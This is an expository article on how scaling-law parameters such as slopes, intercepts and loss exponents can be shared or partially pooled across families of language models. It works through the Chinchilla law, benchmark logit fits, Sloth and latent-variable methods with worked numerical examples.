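# Sharing scaling-law parameters across a model family

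## What does it mean for models of different sizes to share a scaling law?

A scaling law is an equation that predicts how well a language model will perform from the size of the model and the amount of text it trained on. Researchers fit such equations to models they can afford to train, or to models that others have published, and use them to predict how a larger model will perform. Published models often come in sets of different sizes, which seem well suited to this. Meta released Llama 2 in 2023 with 7 billion, 13 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) also describes a 34-billion version, which Meta trained but held back because it had not had time to test its safety. A forecaster can plot the performance of the three released models against the computing power used to train them, fit a line, and extend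 it.

The largest Llama 2 model took a little over 8 × 10^23 arithmetic operations to train, and the smallest took about a tenth of that. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The line therefore has to be extrapolated from three points spanning a factor of ten to roughly a thousand times the compute of the largest. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, so the extrapolation needed to reach the frontier keeps getting longer.

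Three models provide little data for fitting a scaling law, even without extrapolation. A straight line has two unknowns, so three models leave only one spare observation to check it. The most widely used equation for loss has five unknowns, which three finished models cannot determine. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) say in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* that open families usually have three to five sizes, which they consider too few for reliable predictions. Forecasters therefore pool different models, treating them as observations of the same underlying relationship so that each one helps to estimate it.

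### Size, data, compute and score

Three quantities describe the scale of a training run. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens (the words or pieces of words into which software cuts the text), and C is the training compute, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A simple approximation ties them together:

C ≈ 6ND

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains the factor of six in the estimate of training compute. When a model processes a token, each of its N parameters takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about another 4N, so training takes about 6N operations per token. The estimate leaves out some computation that grows with the length of text the model reads at once, which is minor for wide models reading short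 passages. For Llama 3.1 405B, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the figure Meta reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

A model's performance can be measured by its loss or its benchmark score. Loss, written L, measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to each token that came next, so lower is better. A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of test questions that the model gets right. Loss changes smoothly and suits theory, but forecasters usually care about something closer to the benchmark score. The two measures need different equations.

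### The equation for loss

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed the form that most later work uses, often called the Chinchilla law after the model they trained with its help:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the added loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the added loss from training on only D tokens. A and B scale these two terms, while the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

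*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the equation to data recovered from Hoffmann and colleagues' plots and obtained E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the three terms are 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075, which gives a loss of about 1.97. Ten times as many parameters would cut the 0.082 to 0.037 and leave the other two terms unchanged. Most of the loss is the floor, E, so the forecast concerns only the remaining 0.157.

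Excess loss is the loss L minus the irreducible loss E. Plotted against scale on logarithmic axes, it forms a straight line when only one of the two penalties matters or when both shrink in proportion. The curve for raw loss flattens as it approaches E.

There is a catch in drawing any of this against compute. The equation has two inputs and the plot has one. A small model trained for a long time and a large model trained briefly can have the same C and different losses, so a single curve in C exists only once some rule fixes how D goes with N. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, work out the simplest rule, a constant number of tokens per parameter, D = kN. If α and β are also equal, the two penalties merge:

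L = E + (A + B/k^α)/N^α

Since C is then 6kN², excess loss falls as C to the power −α/2, and one curve in compute describes every size. However, the losses of models trained this way determine only the combined coefficient in the brackets, not the separate contributions of A and B.

The curve also depends on how much data each model size is trained on. If a developer trains every size on the same number of tokens, B/D^β is constant, and the curve levels off at E + B/D^β, above the true irreducible loss E. This curve correctly describes how loss changes as N grows and D stays fixed, but a future model trained on ten times as much text will not fall on it.

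### The equation for benchmark scores

A score cannot rise above 100%, and on a multiple-choice test it seldom falls much below what guessing would earn. Forecasters therefore take a straight line in log C and bend it into an S-shape. In the general version that Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, set out, the expected score is

γ + (1 − γ) × σ(a + b log C), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

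Here γ is the score from guessing, 0.25 on a test with four options. σ is the logistic curve, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The intercept a is the family's level at a given amount of compute, and many authors interpret it as efficiency in turning compute into capability. The slope b is the gain per unit of log compute.

The logit transformation turns the curve back into a line. The logit of a score y is ln(y/(1 − y)), the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. Once scores are corrected for guessing, their logits should form a straight line when plotted against log C. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates a slope of 0.79 in log-odds for each tenfold increase in compute. A gain of that size takes a model from 50% to about 69%, or from 90% to about 95%. Because the same slope produces very different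 percentage-point gains at different places on the curve, comparing slopes makes sense only after the transformation.

A forecast can also combine loss and accuracy. Meta predicted Llama 3's benchmark results by first relating compute to the loss on the correct answers, then relating that loss to accuracy with an S-curve.

### Strict families and released families

"Family" has two meanings in this literature, and most of the trouble with family trends starts in the gap between them.

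Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, define a scaled model family as a set of models that share an architecture and training data and differ only in number of parameters (N) and number of training tokens (D). Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, require that N determine every detail of the architecture, including the ratio of width to depth and the type of attention (the mechanism by which a model relates tokens to one another). The proportions must stay constant as N varies. Settings such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) may change with scale as long as they remain suitable. Li and colleagues hold that once the family and the mix of data are fixed, there is one loss for each pair of N and D. Models of different sizes in such a strict family share a scaling law almost by definition.

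A released family is the set of models a developer publishes under one name. Ruan and colleagues use the three sizes of Llama 2 as their example of a family. Llama 2 does not meet the strict definition, because the 70-billion-parameter model uses grouped-query attention, a variant that needs less memory, and the two smaller models do not. Meta also used the largest Llama 3 model to improve the smaller ones after their main training, an advantage the largest could not have had. Developers have no reason to avoid such differences, because they are building products for different budgets, not running a controlled experiment.

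Research on model internals has the same difficulty. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) points out that size in its model families varies along with tokens seen, number of training steps and general recipe, so an apparent effect of size could come from any of them. To address this, the paper adds an analysis of a single family with the recipe held fixed and the token counts matched. Someone forecasting from published models usually cannot control these factors.

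Even for released models, what counts as one family is partly a choice. Maia Polo and colleagues count 30 families in their data, or 53 if base and instruction-tuned models count as separate families.

### Two acts of pooling

People who speak of "the Llama trend" may be doing either of two things, and it helps to keep them apart.

One way for models of different sizes to share a scaling law is to fit a single curve to all the sizes in one family. For Llama 2, the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter models together determine one intercept and one slope, without using any other developer's models. This treats a released family as strict, or nearly so.

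Scaling laws can also share parameters between families, so that Llama 2's slope, for example, is estimated partly from Qwen or Pythia models. Studies differ in how much the families share. According to Maia Polo and colleagues, the best versions of Owen's 2024 regressions have no family-specific parameters, which is complete pooling. Ruan and colleagues let each family have its own intercept and slope. *Sloth* has a shared slope with separate intercepts. Mertens and colleagues also use one slope, but their intercepts belong mostly to developers, so successive generations of Llama get the same intercept apart from an adjustment for release date. For loss, Choshen and colleagues try taking A and α from a published fit and estimating only the other parameters from the new family. Meta also pooled families in its forecast for Llama 3, since the S-curve from loss to accuracy used Llama 2 models,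 which had a different data mix and a different tokenizer (the software that cuts text into tokens).

Sharing a slope between model families assumes that each family has a single slope, so any problem with sharing a slope within a family also affects sharing between families. But even if a family fits its own line perfectly, that line could still be a poor guide to any other family.

### What pooling assumes

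If the scaling law holds, each family forms a straight line when either the logarithm of excess loss or the logit of a benchmark score is plotted against log C. Pooling rests on five assumptions, the fourth of which matters only when families share a slope.

1. The recipe is the same at every size. If one model had better data or a different architecture, its point sits off the line through its siblings. A recipe that changes steadily with size is worse, because the points may still line up. The line is then merely tilted, and nothing on the plot gives it away.

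2. One functional form holds over the whole range. When it does not, the misses have a pattern, with points on one side of the line in the middle and on the other side at both ends. Li and colleagues make a complaint of this kind about the Chinchilla law, which in their view fits best near the middle of the sizes used to estimate it. A wrong value of E bends the line for excess loss. On a benchmark, ignoring γ leaves the weakest models in a flat row at the level of guessing.

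3. Compute and performance mean the same thing for every model. An inconsistency between families moves a whole family sideways or up and down, and its intercept absorbs the shift. That is harmless for the slope and misleading for anyone who reads the intercept as efficiency. Loss per token is an obvious case: Llama 3's tokenizer packs 3.94 characters of English into a token and Llama 2's packs 3.17, so two models that predict the same text equally well would differ by about 24% in loss per token. Inconsistency that varies with size does tilt the line. The table that turns tokens into numbers accounts for about 7% of the parameters in Llama 3.1 8B and half a percent in the 405B, so leaving it out of N, as Kaplan and colleagues do, moves the small model further left than the large one.

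4. The slopes really are equal. If they are not, the families' own lines fan out instead of running parallel. Under a forced common slope, a steep family's small models fall below the fitted line for scores and its large models rise above it.

5. The trend persists beyond the data. This failure is invisible until a larger model arrives and lands to one side of the extended line. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, imitate the situation by fitting the Chinchilla law to cheap training runs only and then plotting it against expensive ones that the fit never used. *From Approximation to Emergence (2026)* treats a scaling law as a local empirical model for this reason, since the slope may differ from one regime to another.

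These possibilities are hard to tell apart with only a few model sizes. Suppose a family's 70-billion-parameter model scores below the line through its 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. Its recipe may have been worse, or the smaller models may have had help that it did not. The true relationship may be curved. Someone may have overstated the 70-billion model's compute, or the 13-billion model may have been a lucky run. All of these explanations fit the same three points, but they lead to quite different forecasts for the next larger model.

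## Which parameters can be shared, and how is a pooled fit computed?

A family's slope is hard to estimate from only three models, but thirty families of that size together provide far more information about slopes in general. How much that information improves the estimate for any one family depends on which coefficients the forecaster allows to vary between families.

Take a single benchmark and F families. Let x be log₁₀ C, and let y be the logit of a model's score, corrected for guessing. If nothing is shared, each family f has its own intercept and its own slope:

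y = a_f + b_f x + scatter

The four degrees of sharing restrict these coefficients to different extents.

| Degree of sharing | Line for family f | Parameters | With 30 families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete pooling | a + bx | 2 | 2 |
| Shared slope | a_f + bx | F + 1 | 31 |
| Partial pooling | a_f + b_f x, where the slopes vary around an average b̄ with standard deviation τ | F + 2 | 32 |
| Separate fits | a_f + b_f x | 2F | 60 |

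All four also need an estimate of σ, the typical scatter of models about their line. The count for partial pooling includes the F intercepts, b̄ and τ. The family slopes are then calculated from these and the data. Statisticians usually call separate fits "no pooling".

### One line, or parallel lines

With complete pooling, as in Owen's regressions, a forecast depends on a model's compute, not on who trained it. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) also fits a two-parameter logistic curve with no family terms, but first discards every model that scored below another model with a lower input value. The resulting curve follows whichever developer did best at each input level, so a rise along it can reflect both the return to scale and a change of developer.

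The same mixing can happen without any selection. Suppose family A has models at 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, with logits of −1.0, −0.2 and 0.6. Family B is newer and has models at 10^24, 10^24.5 and 10^25 FLOP, with logits of 1.2, 1.7 and 2.2. Fitted separately, the families have slopes of 0.8 and 1.0 per tenfold increase in compute. Complete pooling gives 1.09, steeper than either. B has both a better recipe and larger budgets, so the slope of a single line includes the effect of the recipe as well as the effect of compute.

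Separate intercepts remove this error. To compute the shared slope, subtract the family's average x and average y from each of its models, then fit one line through what remains. The result is a weighted average of the families' own slopes, b̂_f:

b = Σ Sxx,f b̂_f / Σ Sxx,f

Sxx,f measures the spread of log compute within family f as the sum of the squared distances of its models' x values from their mean. In the example, Sxx is 2 for A and 0.5 for B, so the shared slope is (2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1.0)/2.5 = 0.84. Each family has three models, but A gets four times as much weight as B because its models cover a wider range of compute. A common slope estimated from dozens of families may therefore depend mostly on a few that cover a wide range of compute.

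A family with only one model has an Sxx of zero, so it contributes nothing to the shared slope. But one model is enough to determine the family's intercept, which gives a complete line when combined with the slope estimated from the other families. This is the main practical reason for sharing slopes.

A shared parameter can predict well even when its true value differs between datasets. *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) compares shared and separate exponents for six kinds of model, such as boosting and random forests, on 18 datasets. For five of the six kinds, replacing each dataset's exponent with one common exponent lowered R² (the share of variation that the fit explains) by less than 0.011. However, separate exponents still gave a better Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises a fit for each extra parameter, and a comparison with shuffled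 data showed that such a small loss is not specific evidence of a common exponent. The paper concludes that the shared exponent compresses the data well but is not a universal constant.

### How partial pooling shrinks a slope

A shared slope assigns every family the common value, even if a family's own data fit a different slope better, while separate fits ignore the data from other families. Partial pooling weighs each family's own data against the common value. It treats the families' true slopes as draws from a normal distribution with mean b̄ and standard deviation τ.

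The first step is to find how noisy a family's own slope is. The least-squares estimate is

b̂_f = Σ(x − x̄)y / Sxx

Each y has scatter with variance σ², so the variance of b̂_f is σ²Σ(x − x̄)²/Sxx², which simplifies to σ²/Sxx. More scatter makes the slope estimate less certain, and a wider range of compute makes it more certain.

There are now two pieces of information about the true slope b_f. The family's data put it near b̂_f with variance σ²/Sxx, and the other families put it near b̄ with variance τ². The best compromise minimises the two squared misses, each divided by its variance:

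(b_f − b̂_f)²/(σ²/Sxx) + (b_f − b̄)²/τ²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

b_f = w b̂_f + (1 − w) b̄, where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²/Sxx)

This weight w is the share of the slope estimate that comes from the family's own data. If τ is zero, w is zero and every family gets the shared slope. If τ is very large, w approaches one and the fits become separate. The formula is exact when the intercepts are free and b̄, τ and σ are known. A model that also draws the intercepts from a distribution has to shrink the intercept and slope together.

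Suppose many other families have given b̄ = 0.9, τ = 0.2 and σ = 0.1. For family A, σ²/Sxx is 0.005 and w is 0.89, so partial pooling moves its slope only from 0.80 to 0.81. For B, w is 0.67 and the slope moves from 1.00 to 0.97. A third family, C, has just two models, one trained with twice the compute of the other, and its own line has a slope of 1.6. Its Sxx is 0.045 and w is 0.15, so its slope moves much further, to 1.01.

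The range of compute affects Sxx more than the number of models does. For Llama 2, whose three models were all trained on the same number of tokens, Sxx is 0.54. Removing the 13-billion-parameter model would only lower it to 0.50.

In practice the forecaster has to estimate τ. The spread of the fitted slopes tends to overestimate it, because noise raises their variance from τ² to τ² + σ²/Sxx. The usual remedy is to estimate all the parameters, including τ, at once. *A practical introduction to ODE modelling in Stan for biological systems* (Hamis, Forslund and colleagues, 2026) shows how to fit all three kinds of pooling with Stan, a free program for Bayesian statistics. Stan steps through possible parameter values, visiting those that fit the data and the prior assumptions well more often. The visited values show which estimates are likely and how uncertain they are. With only a handful of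 families, τ will be among the least certain parameters.

Partial pooling has other limits. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, describe it as splitting each unit's parameter into a shared part and a departure. They warn that the assumed distribution of departures affects the amount of shrinkage, and that partial pooling does not by itself fix confounding or a misspecified model. For example, if every developer gives its small models extra help, all the slopes will be too shallow, and pulling them toward their average will not correct that.

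Two recent analyses of benchmark scores use partial pooling, though both use parameter count N in place of compute. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury et al., 2026) tested whether larger open models have a smaller gap between their accuracy in English and in other languages. It gave each family a random intercept and a random slope on log N, because accuracy may grow at a different rate in each family. The set includes only one Mistral model, too few for a separate fit, so its slope comes from the other families. *AI Cartography* (2026) lets the effect of log N vary with a model's architecture, the benchmark, the contributor, the type of deployment, and combinations of these, because an average slope alone does not show how reliable a scaling law is.

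### What a shared slope commits a forecaster to

Lines with the same slope never cross. If family B is ahead of family A at one level of compute, it is ahead at every level, and by the same number of logits. The horizontal distance between the lines is constant too, so the whole difference comes down to one compute multiplier:

multiplier = 10^((a_B − a_A)/b)

With the shared slope of 0.84, the invented families differ by 0.64 logits, so family A needs about 5.8 times as much compute as B to reach the same score, whether B trained with 10^22 or 10^27 FLOP. This constant multiplier is why people can read an intercept as a developer's efficiency.

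With separate lines for the same six models, the compute ratio between the families changes with scale. A needs 5.6 times the compute to match a B model trained with 10^24 FLOP, 10 times at 10^25 and about 18 times at 10^26. The lines cross at 10^21 FLOP, and below that A is more efficient. So a statement such as "B is six times as efficient" is well defined only if the slopes are equal or the scale is given.

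For loss, the exponents are the natural parameters to share. A tokenizer that packs more text into each token raises loss per token by some factor. In the Chinchilla law, that factor multiplies E, A and B, and the lower token count changes B again, but α and β stay the same. Two families can therefore share both exponents even when their losses are not comparable, though sharing E would be a mistake.

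### Sharing the link between capability and task

Ruan and colleagues' observational scaling law puts a short list of capabilities between compute and the task being forecast. They let each family have its own relationship between compute and capabilities, and pool across families when fitting the relationship between capabilities and the task.

The procedure starts with the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on standard benchmarks in areas such as knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. Principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combinations of scores that vary most across models, reduces the scores to three numbers per model. The three account for about 97% of the variation, and the first alone for nearly 80%. Ruan and colleagues interpret the first as general capability, the second as reasoning and the third as programming. Because the three numbers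 are weighted sums of published scores, anyone can calculate them for any model with those scores, even if its developer has not disclosed its compute.

Write S for a model's three capabilities. The law then relates them to compute within each family:

S ≈ u_f log C + v_f

Each family f has its own u_f, the rate at which it turns compute into capability, and v_f, its starting level, so this stage fits each family separately.

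The pooled stage links capability to the target task, which might be an arithmetic problem or a test of a model acting as an agent:

score ≈ σ(w·S + c)

The weights w and the constant c have no subscript f because all families share them. Two models with the same three capabilities should therefore do equally well on the task, whoever made them. Each new task needs four coefficients (three weights and a constant), whereas separate fits for 21 families would need 42. Ruan and colleagues also allow a scaling factor between 0.8 and 1, which came out at 1 in most of their experiments. They estimate w and c by least squares. In their standard test, they fit these to the 47 models that used no more compute than Llama 2 7B.

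Substituting the first equation into the second gives each family a line against compute on the logit scale, with slope w·u_f and intercept w·v_f + c, where only u_f and v_f are specific to the family. Lines for different families can cross, but a family's u_f and v_f must be the same for every task.

The final step expresses capability in units of compute. Call the quantity inside the logistic curve P = w·S + c. For Llama 2, a regression of P on log C over its three models gives a line with slope w_L and intercept b_L. For any other model, this line can be read backwards:

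log C_equivalent = (P − b_L)/w_L

A model's Llama-2-equivalent compute is the compute that a Llama 2 model would have needed to reach the same P. Suppose Llama 2's line gives P = 0.8 at 10^24 FLOP, and another developer's model reaches 0.8 with 2 × 10^23. That model has a Llama-2-equivalent compute of 10^24 FLOP, and its recipe is five times as efficient as Llama 2's at that level. The unit is convenient for plotting a hundred models on one axis, but it depends on the task because w does. It also relies on a line fitted to only three models, so the value for a model far stronger than Llama 2 70B is an extrapolation.

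The law needs a value for S to make a forecast. For an existing model, S comes from its benchmark scores, and the shared map converts it into a forecast. For a larger, untrained model, S has to come from u_f and v_f, which must be estimated from the family's own three to five models. Pooling does not make those estimates more certain. Maia Polo and colleagues make this point when they say that Ruan and colleagues solve a different problem, in which the target model has already been trained. For their own comparisons, Maia Polo and colleagues adapted Ruan and colleagues' method by predicting the principal components from compute, with a slope common to all families.

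Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the main capability component in Ruan and colleagues' method is a stand-in for model size, because scale affects benchmark scores so strongly. The method also ignores measurement error, so the components absorb quirks of the particular benchmarks. In Kearns's alternative, capabilities depend on scale, and benchmark scores reflect them imperfectly. The objection is serious for anyone who wants to know what "general capability" is, but it matters less for prediction. Ruan and colleagues' components predicted the performance of stronger models better than parameter count or compute did, so they must contain information about model families that scale alone does not.

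### Sloth: shared returns to size and data

Sloth, the model of Maia Polo and colleagues, is built for the case that the observational law leaves open, a larger member of a family that nobody has yet trained. It also places a few skills between resources and scores, but now the coefficients on resources are common to all families. For skill k in family f,

skill = a_fk + p_k log N + q_k log D + r_k (log N)(log D)

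Only the intercepts a_fk differ between families. They absorb the effects of data quality, post-training and everything else that N and D leave out. Each benchmark's score is a logistic function of a weighted sum of the skills plus a constant, with a floor at chance level. One model's scores on several benchmarks are enough to determine a new family's intercepts.

Using skills also reduces the number of parameters. For 12 benchmarks, three skills and F families, Sloth has 69 + 3F parameters. A model that fits each benchmark separately, with a shared slope on compute and family intercepts, has 36 + 12F. With 30 families, Sloth has 159 parameters and the separate fits have 396. Sloth has fewer because it assumes that a family's 12 intercepts are combinations of three, one per skill.

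Maia Polo and colleagues fit all the parameters jointly by gradient descent, which takes seconds on a laptop. They minimise a Huber loss, which grows linearly rather than quadratically for all but the smallest errors, so that a few odd scores do not dominate the fit. The loss can have several local minima, so they recommend trying several starting points. Even the best fit does not determine the skills uniquely, because one can mix the skills together and adjust the benchmark weights to compensate without changing any prediction. They therefore add a step to find a mixture that is easy to interpret, and the names "reasoning", "knowledge" and "instruction following" depend on that step. In the most flexible version, a small neural network, constrained to be increasing, replaces the logistic curve.

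Families with shared coefficients can still have different slopes against compute, because N and D enter separately. If a family's models all trained on the same number of tokens, log C rises one for one with log N, and the skill's slope is p_k + r_k log D. With a positive r_k, families trained on more data have steeper lines. Maia Polo and colleagues included the product term after noticing that, on two benchmarks, scores hardly rose with size in Pythia, which had little training data, but rose steeply in Qwen 2, which had much more. Even if r_k is zero, a family that increases only N has a slope of p_k, and one that increases N and D in proportion has a slope of (p_k + q_k)/2. The compute multiplier is fixed only when p_k = q_k and r_k = 0, in which case Sloth reduces to a shared slope on log C.

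Sloth does force families to agree about something else, the best way to divide compute between N and D. Let u = log N and v = log D. With a fixed budget, C = 6ND means that u + v equals a constant, l = log(C/6). Replacing v by l − u turns the skill into

a_fk + q_k l + (p_k − q_k + r_k l)u − r_k u²

The family's intercept is a constant in this expression, so it changes the height of the curve and not the position of its peak. If r_k is positive, the peak is at

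u = (p_k − q_k + r_k l)/(2r_k)

which contains nothing about the family. The same holds for a benchmark that draws on several skills, since their intercepts only add another constant. It would be wrong to take this as a discovery that all developers should split their compute in the same way, because the equation has no room for any other answer. The Chinchilla law does have room. Its best N for a given budget is proportional to (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)), so two families with the same exponents but different A and B have different optima.

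The formula for the peak also fails when r_k is zero or negative, because there is then no peak and the best choice is at one end of the range the analyst permits. Maia Polo and colleagues limit N and D to the range of their data, and many of their best choices are at those limits. For a budget of 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, the best model for reasoning has 72 billion parameters (a limit) and is trained on 0.45 trillion tokens, and the best for knowledge has 2.15 billion parameters and is trained on 15 trillion tokens (also a limit).

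### Treating the intercepts as random

*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) keeps Sloth's equation for skills, in which all families share the coefficients on log N, log D and their product. However, it treats each family's intercept, which is a free parameter in Sloth, as a draw from a normal distribution. This partial pooling moves the intercept of a family with little data closer to the average.

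The change suits the data because Cai and colleagues have 285 models in 170 families, fewer than two per family, when fine-tuned versions are counted as separate families. In Sloth, every new family adds parameters, and adding families does not make any single intercept more certain. The framework of Cai and colleagues avoids this problem by averaging over the possible values of each intercept and estimating only the shared quantities. They prove that these estimates converge on the true values as the number of families grows, even if the number of models in each family stays fixed, provided that the statistical model is correct. The intercepts for different skills can also be correlated. The estimated correlation between a family's intercepts for mathematics and logical reasoning is above 0.5, so a good result in one raises the forecast for the other.

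Cai and colleagues make the results easier to interpret in two further ways. They use AIC to set the number of skills at four, and tie each skill to one benchmark that measures only that skill: MATH for mathematics, IFEval for following instructions, HellaSwag for common sense and BBH for logical and linguistic reasoning. They also model scores with a beta distribution, a flexible distribution between 0 and 1, around the logistic curve. Together with the uncertainty in the parameters and in the family's intercept, this gives a prediction interval for a larger model, whereas Sloth gives a single number.

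Two families with identical coefficients can appear to have quite different slopes if they divide added compute differently between parameters (N) and tokens (D). For the common-sense skill, the estimated coefficients are 0.84 on log N and 0.38 on log D. Ignoring the small product term, a family that grows only in parameters gains 0.84 per unit of log compute, while one that grows equally in parameters and tokens gains 0.61.

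The recommended split also depends on how the analyst defines the skills. Sloth combines MATH and BBH into one reasoning skill that favours large models. When Cai and colleagues separate the two, they find that BBH favours large models and MATH favours long training. At 6.4 × 10^22 FLOP, their optimum for BBH has 71 billion parameters and about 2 tokens per parameter, while their optimum for MATH has 0.7 billion parameters and about 21,000 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. These extreme results again come from the limits on N and D, so they are not suitable as training recipes.

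Cai and colleagues assume that all families have the same coefficients on size and data, which amounts to setting τ to zero. Their prediction intervals therefore account for error in estimating the common coefficients, but not for differences in the coefficients between families. They name family-specific slopes as a direction for future work, and suggest that base models and their post-trained versions may gain differently from extra parameters or tokens. If slopes do vary, the intervals will be too narrow, and the shortfall will grow as forecasts extend further beyond the largest model in the data.

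## Do different model families have the same slope?

A shared slope assumes that τ, the spread of slopes between families, is zero. Fits to published models give slopes that vary widely. But experiments that change one ingredient and then train models at a range of sizes mostly give slopes within a few per cent of one another, with some clear exceptions.

### Loss parameters in more than 40 families

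The broadest survey is by Choshen and colleagues, who collected training records for 485 models in more than 40 families, including Pythia, OPT, OLMo, Bloom and GPT-3. They fitted the Chinchilla law separately to each family with at least three models, and found that all five parameters differed widely between families. On this evidence, a new family may need its own scaling law.

E, A and B would differ even between families that improve at the same rate, because tokenizers and test texts change the scale of the loss. The exponents α and β matter more for comparing slopes. They also varied, but two families can have nearly the same curve even when their fitted exponents are quite different.

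Choshen and colleagues found a sign of this when they applied principal component analysis to the five fitted parameters. Three components explained 99.49% of the variance, so the five parameters behave almost like three. One component ties A to α and another ties B to β. When they plotted log A against α, most families fell close to a straight line, and the same was true of B and β.

The algebra of the law makes such a line likely. The size penalty can be rewritten as

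A/N^α = exp(ln A − α ln N)

A is therefore the penalty for a model with one parameter, which is an enormous extrapolation from data on models with billions. Suppose the data fix the penalty at some typical size N₀, where it equals p. Then

ln A = ln p + α ln N₀

For N₀ = 10^9, ln N₀ is about 20.7, so if noise raises the estimate of α by 0.05, A has to rise by a factor of 2.8 to keep the curve passing through the data. Plotting many such estimates would give a line even if every family had the same true exponent. The same line would also appear if the true exponents differed but the families had similar penalties at typical sizes, so we can't tell from the correlation whether the true exponents differ.

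Different exponents can also fit nearly the same losses if the irreducible loss E is free to vary. Besiroglu and colleagues' values are E = 1.817, A = 482 and α = 0.348. Changing these to E = 1.780, A = 197 and α = 0.30, with the data penalty unchanged, moves the curve by no more than 0.003 between 1 billion and 10 billion parameters. Choshen and colleagues report that retraining the same model from a different random start can change its loss by up to 3.5%, or about 0.08 here, so no one could distinguish the two curves using a realistic set of models in that range. At a trillion parameters the curves differ by 0.02, and the one with the smaller exponent is lower because its irreducible loss is lower. The exponent alone is therefore a poor guide to which family will do better at scale.

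*Skaling* (2026) describes the same difficulty when fitting the law. Other coefficients can easily shift to offset a change in E, so a wide valley of different solutions gives nearly identical loss surfaces, and an optimiser may stop anywhere in it. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveys published scaling laws and refits them under different choices, such as the form of the law, the definition of N and C, the starting values and whether to include mid-training checkpoints. Papers often don't report these choices, which has probably contributed to their contradictory conclusions. Choshen and colleagues use mid-training checkpoints and assume that the learning-rate schedule does not matter, so their β may absorb some of the schedule's effect.

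Some of the exceptions in their data look more like real differences. T5-Pile, the only model family with separate parts for reading and writing text, departs from the usual pattern. Four other families have a different relationship between B and β, and all four were trained with several passes over their data. That makes sense, since a model should learn less from a token it has already seen than from a new one, and D counts both equally. One point, from a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, has a β above 4. That would mean doubling the data cuts the data penalty more than sixteenfold, which is hard to believe.

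A more reliable way to compare is to fix the exponents and see whether anything is lost. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) does this for optimisers, the rules that adjust a model's parameters in response to its errors. Separate Chinchilla fits for each optimiser gave unreliable parameters, so the paper instead uses the same E, A, B, α and β for all of them and replaces N with ρ_N N and D with ρ_D D, where each optimiser has its own ρ_N and ρ_D. An optimiser with ρ_D = 1.2 gets as much from 100 tokens as the reference optimiser gets from 120. This fit was much more stable, which is a practical reason to share exponents but does not prove that they are equal. Similarly, Choshen and colleagues could often predict a new family's losses using A and α taken from another family.

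For benchmark scores, centring log N before fitting is a simpler, partial fix. Romanou and colleagues do this so that a family's intercept is its level at an average size and no longer depends on a distant extrapolation. They also let intercepts and slopes be correlated. Their model gives each family its own slope as a precaution, which is not evidence that the slopes differ.

### Straight lines in released families

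Ruan and colleagues plotted their main capability component against log compute and found a straight line in each family with a consistent recipe, with R² above 0.9. This supports using a line within a family. It is very little evidence about whether the lines are parallel, because R² measures how closely the points follow their own line, and families with different slopes can all have a high R². They did not test whether one common slope would fit all the families.

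An R² of 0.9 also leaves the slope itself surprisingly uncertain when a family has few models. For a line through n points, the ratio of the slope to its standard error is

√(R²(n − 2)/(1 − R²))

With three models and R² = 0.9, the slope is 3 times its standard error. That would be respectable in a large sample, but three models leave only one degree of freedom, so the 95% confidence interval extends 12.7 standard errors each way, more than four times the slope itself. With five models and the same R², the interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.6 times the estimate. Families could produce these lines whether their true slopes are identical or very different.

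Slopes on this scale are also hard to compare because the capability components are weighted sums of raw benchmark scores, which flatten as they approach their maximum. A strong family can therefore have a shallower line than a weak one even if both gain equally in log-odds.

Two studies of more recent models do report different slopes. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), the measure is the error of a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. On logarithmic axes, the error fell along a straight line as model size grew in each of five open families, and every model lay within 0.018 of its family's line. The rates were far apart:

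| Family | Error after each doubling of size, relative to before | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemma-4 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| OLMo-3 | 0.89 | 0.17 |
| Ministral-3 | 0.93 | 0.10 |

The largest exponent is nearly four times the smallest. Four of the families have only 13 models in total, so individual slopes are uncertain, but that is a wide range to attribute to noise. However, all five families can share one exponent in a second law, for the number of labelled examples the probe needs, with only a constant changing between families.

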